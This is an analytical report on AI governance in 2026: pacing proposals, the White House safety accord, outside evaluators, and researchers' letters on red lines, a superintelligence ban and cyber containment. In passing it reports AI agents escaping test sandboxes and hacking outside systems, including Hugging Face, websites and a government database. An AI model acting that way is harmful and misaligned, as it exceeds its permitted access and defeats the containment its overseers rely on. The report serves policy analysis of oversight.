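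- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if nobody else did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need the government's help, because competition law could forbid such agreements.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

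Amodei considers the embedded evaluators the key to verification, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators could notice things that counting chips would never reveal, such as a team skipping a safety test to meet a deadline. They could therefore help with the "last mile" problem that Brundage described.

But evaluators chosen by an American company would reassure its American competitors more than they would reassure Beijing. China would have to trust them, and Washington would want equally independent evaluators inside Chinese laboratories. Amodei also hopes to slow down without giving up the American lead, but Salib has argued that China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place.

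Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei the same day. Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Stanciuc. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Demis Hassabis also supported the call.

Others questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors it could eventually compete for $30 trillion a year in sales. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself and wants society to stop giving Amodei so much power.

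AI companies have commercial reasons both to support and to oppose a general slowdown. It would help the leader keep its lead, but it would also delay the products that investors were paying for.

### Trump, Sacks and Congress

Trump rejected the appeal on 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never materialise. The next day he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that his alternative to new rules is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

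David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, gave a more substantial reply. He wrote that the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

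Sacks is right about a company that wants to slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the July incidents. His reply is much weaker for companies that want to slow down together, which is why Amodei had asked the US government to exempt such agreements from competition law. Liability also comes too late for the harms that worry Amodei most, since a company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

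Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to hold back newer rivals. Whether regulation would have that effect depends on the rules. Expensive audits for every developer would favour companies that can afford them. A limit on only the most advanced models would restrict the leaders first and might help others catch up. But if every company slowed by the same amount, the leaders would keep their lead.

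Trump's suspicion was almost the reverse of Sacks's, because he saw regulation as a threat to the leading companies rather than as protection from competition. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. He told CNN that rushing to regulate AI in an emergency session would mean losing the race, and that he would rather the companies took the lead on safety. According to Garekar, leaders of both parties in Congress thought something should happen but had no firm plan. Individual members had suggested measures against biological and nuclear risks from AI, or a ban on superintelligence.

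Democrats saw an opportunity before the November elections. According to ifeng, which cites the Washington Post, former President Obama privately urged the party's leaders to put AI regulation at the centre of their agenda and saw the companies' call as positive. The Post also reported that some Republicans were uneasy about Trump's lack of concern. The employees' letter did not persuade Trump, to whom it was addressed, but it may therefore have helped politicians who already wanted to act, as Mowshowitz's second reader expected.

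### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed a safety accord with six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the other signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

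- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

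The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility that these measures will eventually become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

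Under the accord, outsiders would check the companies' work, which is part of what Amodei wanted. The letter's signatories get almost nothing they asked for, since the terms Mascellino reports include no limit on speed, no international effort and no work on tools for pacing. An auditor could have much less access than an embedded evaluator, and would report to the company's own board. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings or send them to a government.

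A company that ignored the accord would risk its reputation and perhaps a tougher law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's failures. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls would not have helped much if the people in charge ignored the findings, although an independent board committee might have helped.

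The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, speaking for the administration, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang, whose company sells chips to most of the others, had previously dismissed the risks as overblown.

### The November essay and the promises kept

Amodei returned to the subject in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally.

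On China, he still supports both safety talks and American controls on chip exports, and he applauds the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. He still thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This puts him closer to people who want to keep America's lead than to those who want a halt.

Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The plan depends on this claim, because if nobody can make a superintelligence safe, as Scher and colleagues fear, a slower race would only postpone the disaster.

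Anthropic has begun to follow some of its own proposals. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the company already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. That is less than a quarter of the shortest delay Anthropic has asked Congress to consider. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training.

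The companies have done more about outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Request | Response by early December 2026 | Result |
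|---|---|---|
| An international effort to build tools for pacing | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; Trump rejected a slowdown | Praised by companies, not taken up by the White House |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting them | Adopted voluntarily by two companies |
| Internal controls and outside audits | Six companies signed the White House accord | Promised, without enforcement |
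| Government help for companies to slow down together | Sacks replied that they needed nobody's permission | Brushed aside |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | Anthropic introduced a 14-day version | Adopted by one company, not required by law |
| Coordination with China on safety | Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | Begun, without any limit on speed |

The employees deserve little credit for the agreement with China, because the two governments were already discussing a hotline in May. They deserve more for the evaluators, whom Amodei described as a way to verify pacing, although OpenAI and Anthropic were also under pressure to account for the July break-ins.

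Both companies could still withdraw from these arrangements if they became too costly. Anthropic went public in November, so it now has many more investors who might object to a long delay. A law would be harder to abandon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Trump could veto any bill they passed, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

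## What researchers asked for and how it was received

Researchers outside the companies started before the employees did, and at first they asked for more. In 2024 and 2025 they asked governments to create an international body, agree on prohibitions and ban superintelligence. Their two main letters of autumn 2026 ask governments for much less. The September letter addresses only AI companies, and the October letter proposes an organisation that would write technical standards and keep a register of accidents.

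| Call | Signatories | What it asks for | Binding? | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement, September 2024 | Senior Chinese and Western AI scientists | A body to make sure states adopt minimum safety measures; research funds | In part, since access to markets could depend on compliance | States and developers |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | 200 at launch; over 300 people and 90 organisations by July 2026 | International prohibitions, with verification | Yes | Governments |
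| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000 | A ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it | Yes, but it names no law or treaty | Nobody in particular |
| Evaluators' letter, September 2026 | Over 100 experts | Outside evaluators inside every frontier company | No | AI companies |
| Cybersecurity letter, 13 October 2026 | 420, from 34 countries | Isolation of some models, a standards body and an incident register | Reporting would be compulsory, but with no stated penalty | Developers; it doesn't specify who would create the body |

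### Minimum measures and market access

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for an international body to connect national AI safety authorities and make sure every state adopted a few basic measures. States would register models, require disclosure, and set "tripwires" to warn of dangerous abilities. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels) reprints the recommendations in full. Fortune (2024) described the body as a long-term aim, but the scientists called it an "initial coordination mechanism" and expected states to go further later.

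Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves, seeking power or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Each red line would have an early-warning threshold set below it, and models under that threshold would need only light testing. If a model passed the threshold, its developer would have to submit a detailed argument that it was safe, and a government could require independent experts to approve the argument before training continued.

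States could enforce all this by closing their markets to developers that did not comply. This would work better than the import bans that Trager and colleagues proposed, because it is much easier for a government to block the sale of an AI model than to identify goods made with AI's help. It would also give some power to countries that have AI customers but no frontier developers.

The scientists' most expensive request was for independent safety research, with funding that would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development.

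No government has created the body. A network of national AI safety institutes first met two months after Venice, but China was not a member and the network could not make anyone adopt anything. A later statement from the dialogues asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and a body to coordinate standards and verification. According to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the scientists then met senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

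### The red lines call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never use it for. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They want the rules to have "robust enforcement mechanisms", and suggest a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and a verification body modelled on the IAEA. Of the five calls, this one comes closest to Belfield's agency.

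The call leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but the organisers give examples. Some would restrict how people use AI, by banning its use to launch nuclear weapons or impersonate humans. Others would restrict what AI systems can do, by banning systems that nobody can shut down.

Some of these would be much easier to verify than others. Anyone can test whether a chatbot pretends to be human, but no outsider can inspect the software in another country's nuclear command centre. A ban on AI that is more persuasive than human experts would first need an agreed way to measure persuasion.

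The example on self-improvement also has a large gap. It would forbid AI systems from significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company could automate its AI research as long as a manager approved. The organisers seem to have noticed this. In September 2026 they and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement itself.

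The organisers argue that medium-sized countries can write binding rules without the great powers, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines. A country can give up its own landmines whatever its neighbours do. But the United States and China are home to most of the frontier developers, so an AI treaty without them would bind few of the companies it was meant to govern, unless its members used their markets as leverage, as the Venice scientists suggested.

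### What the deadline produced

As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on red lines, and less than four weeks of the year remain. The organisers had hoped for less than their call demanded: by the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a statement by willing countries starting them.

They also hoped that the UN's scientific panel would write a brief on red lines, but it wrote about the OpenAI incident instead. They hoped the Geneva dialogue in July would publish a list of prohibitions, but the chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence" did not include one.

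Governments came closest to negotiating in September, when 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). This is probably the same initiative that Linford describes as twenty countries and the EU asking the UN for a watchdog. That request fell short of a negotiation, and neither the United States nor China joined. Guterres's one-year deadline for a global framework (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026) falls in late November 2027, almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

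Talks on autonomous weapons show how slow international negotiation can be. Governments have discussed the weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. At a forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials wanted talks on a binding treaty to begin at the convention's review conference in November. The Future of Life Institute, which titled its 2026 account *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, now wants to take the issue elsewhere.

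Companies have been more willing to make promises. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, a commitment that resembles one of the campaign's example red lines. But CeSIA, which helps run the campaign, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

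The campaign itself reports less formal progress. Diplomats from more than twenty countries have engaged with it, and participants at each of six workshops independently raised the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children. The organisers see this as a sign of convergence, though people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are likely to agree on much already. The organisers also count US Vice President Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is very hard to reconcile with the administration's rejection of global governance.

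### A ban on superintelligence

The shortest and most demanding of the calls is a statement published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) overstated the request's scope by applying it to all AGI.

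The statement received more than 50,000 signatures, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, whose own 2023 letter had warned of extinction from AI. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right. Dean Ball and other critics objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work, and that a ban would be very difficult to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that people have more reason to work out the details once they see that many others share the goal.

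That reply has some merit, since MIRI published a detailed draft treaty a month later. In July 2026 Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter on pacing, which also left out who would act and when. So vagueness may not have been Ball's main objection to the earlier statement.

No government has adopted the ban, although some members of the US Congress have suggested one. The institute now also asks for steps that countries could take alone. After the September debates at the UN, Aguirre, who runs the institute, called on every country to license AI systems before companies develop and release them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, shut unsafe companies out of its market, and halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement. A single government could do the first three immediately, but it could halt recursive self-improvement only on its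 own territory.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 more than 100 experts signed a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum calling on every frontier company to admit outside evaluators. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) reports the letter alongside an Australian professor's proposal for an agency like those for aviation and nuclear energy. The proposal is separate from the letter, which contains no requests to governments.

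Amodei and Altman had already promised to admit such evaluators, so the letter was most useful for the conditions it proposed. It said evaluators should have the same access as a senior employee, protection from retaliation and full control over what they write, and that no payment should depend on their findings.

The companies have met these conditions only in part, because both Anthropic and OpenAI kept some right to redact the evaluators' reports. Some redaction is reasonable when a report might reveal how to break into a system. But because the company decides what counts as confidential, an evaluator with a damaging finding may have to negotiate over how much of it to publish. The signatories want embedded evaluation to complement other outside oversight, not replace it.

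### The October letter

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) appeared on 13 October and is the most specific of the calls. Many of its 420 signatories are specialists in computer security. David Lie of the University of Toronto told Nichols that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security because they were concerned about models breaking out during tests (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

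In their letter, the signatories say the summer's break-ins may show the importance of alignment, or may equally be "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They want better alignment and stronger sandboxes, and expect far more damaging incidents without immediate changes. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore sign the letter, much as people who disagreed about a slowdown could sign the employees' letter.

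Its first recommendation is that organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models adopt strong containment at once, beginning by "airgapping" the models, or disconnecting them from the internet. If OpenAI had airgapped its July test, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. An airgap would not necessarily have stopped them from messaging one another or attacking OpenAI's machines on their side of the gap.

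Isolation also makes a model much less useful, and a company can't sell an isolated model over the internet. The letter does not define "cyber-capable", and a broad reading could cover most leading models, including some already on sale. The signatories accept that isolation has these drawbacks, and treat the airgap only as a starting point.

The researchers want an international body to standardise, in consultation with governments and experts, the best ways to align and contain models that have more access to the outside world. The body would also record containment failures. Developers would have to report every such failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

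These recommendations fit together well. Models start offline, the body sets conditions for connecting them, and incident reports show which conditions were too loose. But the body does not exist yet, so a company that followed the first recommendation today would have no agreed way to connect its model. It would have to wait or write its own rules as companies do now.

The register may be the most valuable part. The publication Human Resources Director reported that Google's Gemini hacked three websites during a cybersecurity test in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Google had noticed the problem quickly and been required to report it, other companies would have had time to check their own sandboxes. Delayed publication is sensible too. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before the public, so that criminals can't use the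 flaw before the maker fixes it.

Someone would have to make companies report, but the letter does not specify who. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, but OpenAI failed to file one in May. Australia has proposed a legal duty to report rogue AI incidents to the authorities. If enough countries passed such laws, an international register could collect the resulting reports.

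### Why this is not an IAEA

Nichols's headline calls the proposed body a regulator, and the Reuters story *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* describes it as enforcing rules. Reuters also reports that the scientists wanted models to be subject to independent oversight. The letter does not use the phrase "independent oversight" or give the body any power to enforce rules. It proposes a mild form of oversight in which outsiders would help write the standards and could eventually read about the failures.

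Unlike the IAEA, the scientists' body would have no inspectors and no procedure for reporting a country to the Security Council. It could not count chips, enter a data centre or stop a training run, so it would do little to deter a government from secretly building a superintelligence.

A better nuclear precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges states to report accidents whose radiation could cross borders. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect a month later. They moved quickly partly because a duty to report requires little of states until an accident happens. Chernobyl also shows the limits of relying on reports, since the Soviet Union announced the accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. An AI break-in releases nothing that other countries could detect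 in this way, although its victims may notice it.

### How the October letter was received

Two weeks before the letter came out, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board". It would handle incident reports and also regulate testing and the release of models, which would make it much stronger than the body the scientists want. Nearly 70 of the signatories are Canadian, and two of them lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Another, Gillian Hadfield, sits on the prime minister's AI advisory council.

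Elsewhere the response was weaker. Henna Virkkunen had told Reuters four days earlier that the AI Act was enough for Europe, and the White House accord of September had left American companies to police themselves. The Trump administration did lift its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, but it did so two days before the letter, so the change was not a response to it.

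In his November speech, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for common standards, as the letter had, but he also asked for verification, which the scientists had left out. None of the three news reports of the letter quotes a reply from an AI company.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's break-ins partially tested that idea. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they brought AI safety to the Security Council, and on the day of its meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Governments responded with speeches, declarations and a US-Chinese incident channel, but no binding international rule. Either the break-ins were too small to count as the crisis Chatham House had in mind,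 or a crisis isn't enough by itself.

### Signatures and surveys

These five calls represent fewer people than their totals suggest, because some of the same people were involved in several of them. Hinton belongs to the group behind the Venice statement and signed the other four calls. Bengio attended the Venice meeting and signed at least three of the others. Both chairs of the UN panel, Bengio and Maria Ressa, had signed the red lines call before their appointment. A government that dislikes the panel's findings could easily use those signatures as an excuse to dismiss them, although the signatures don't make the findings wrong.

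Support is still broad. Backers of the red lines call include OpenAI's chief scientist, a senior figure at Anthropic, and people at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Outside science, the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, range from the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders.

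Few people with the power to act have signed these calls. The red lines call lists *former* heads of state and ministers among its supporters, and its featured signatories do not include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun did not sign the October letter, although it accepts much of his complaint about bad sandboxes. Even researchers who agree on the engineering may not want an international body.

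A letter can't show what proportion of researchers agree with it, because nobody knows how many saw it and declined to sign. Surveys are better for this, but their questions have covered slightly different things. The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite found that many AI researchers feared an extremely bad outcome, but it didn't show which rules they would support. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put a lot of trust in international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and very little in national militaries. That is encouraging for supporters of a UN body, but the survey predates every proposal here, and researchers who trust an organisation may not want it to inspect their laboratories.

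Polling released with the superintelligence statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The poll came from the campaign's side and covered only the United States. It indicates public support for a delay, but it does not show whether Americans would accept foreign inspectors in their data centres, or would still want to wait if China refused to.
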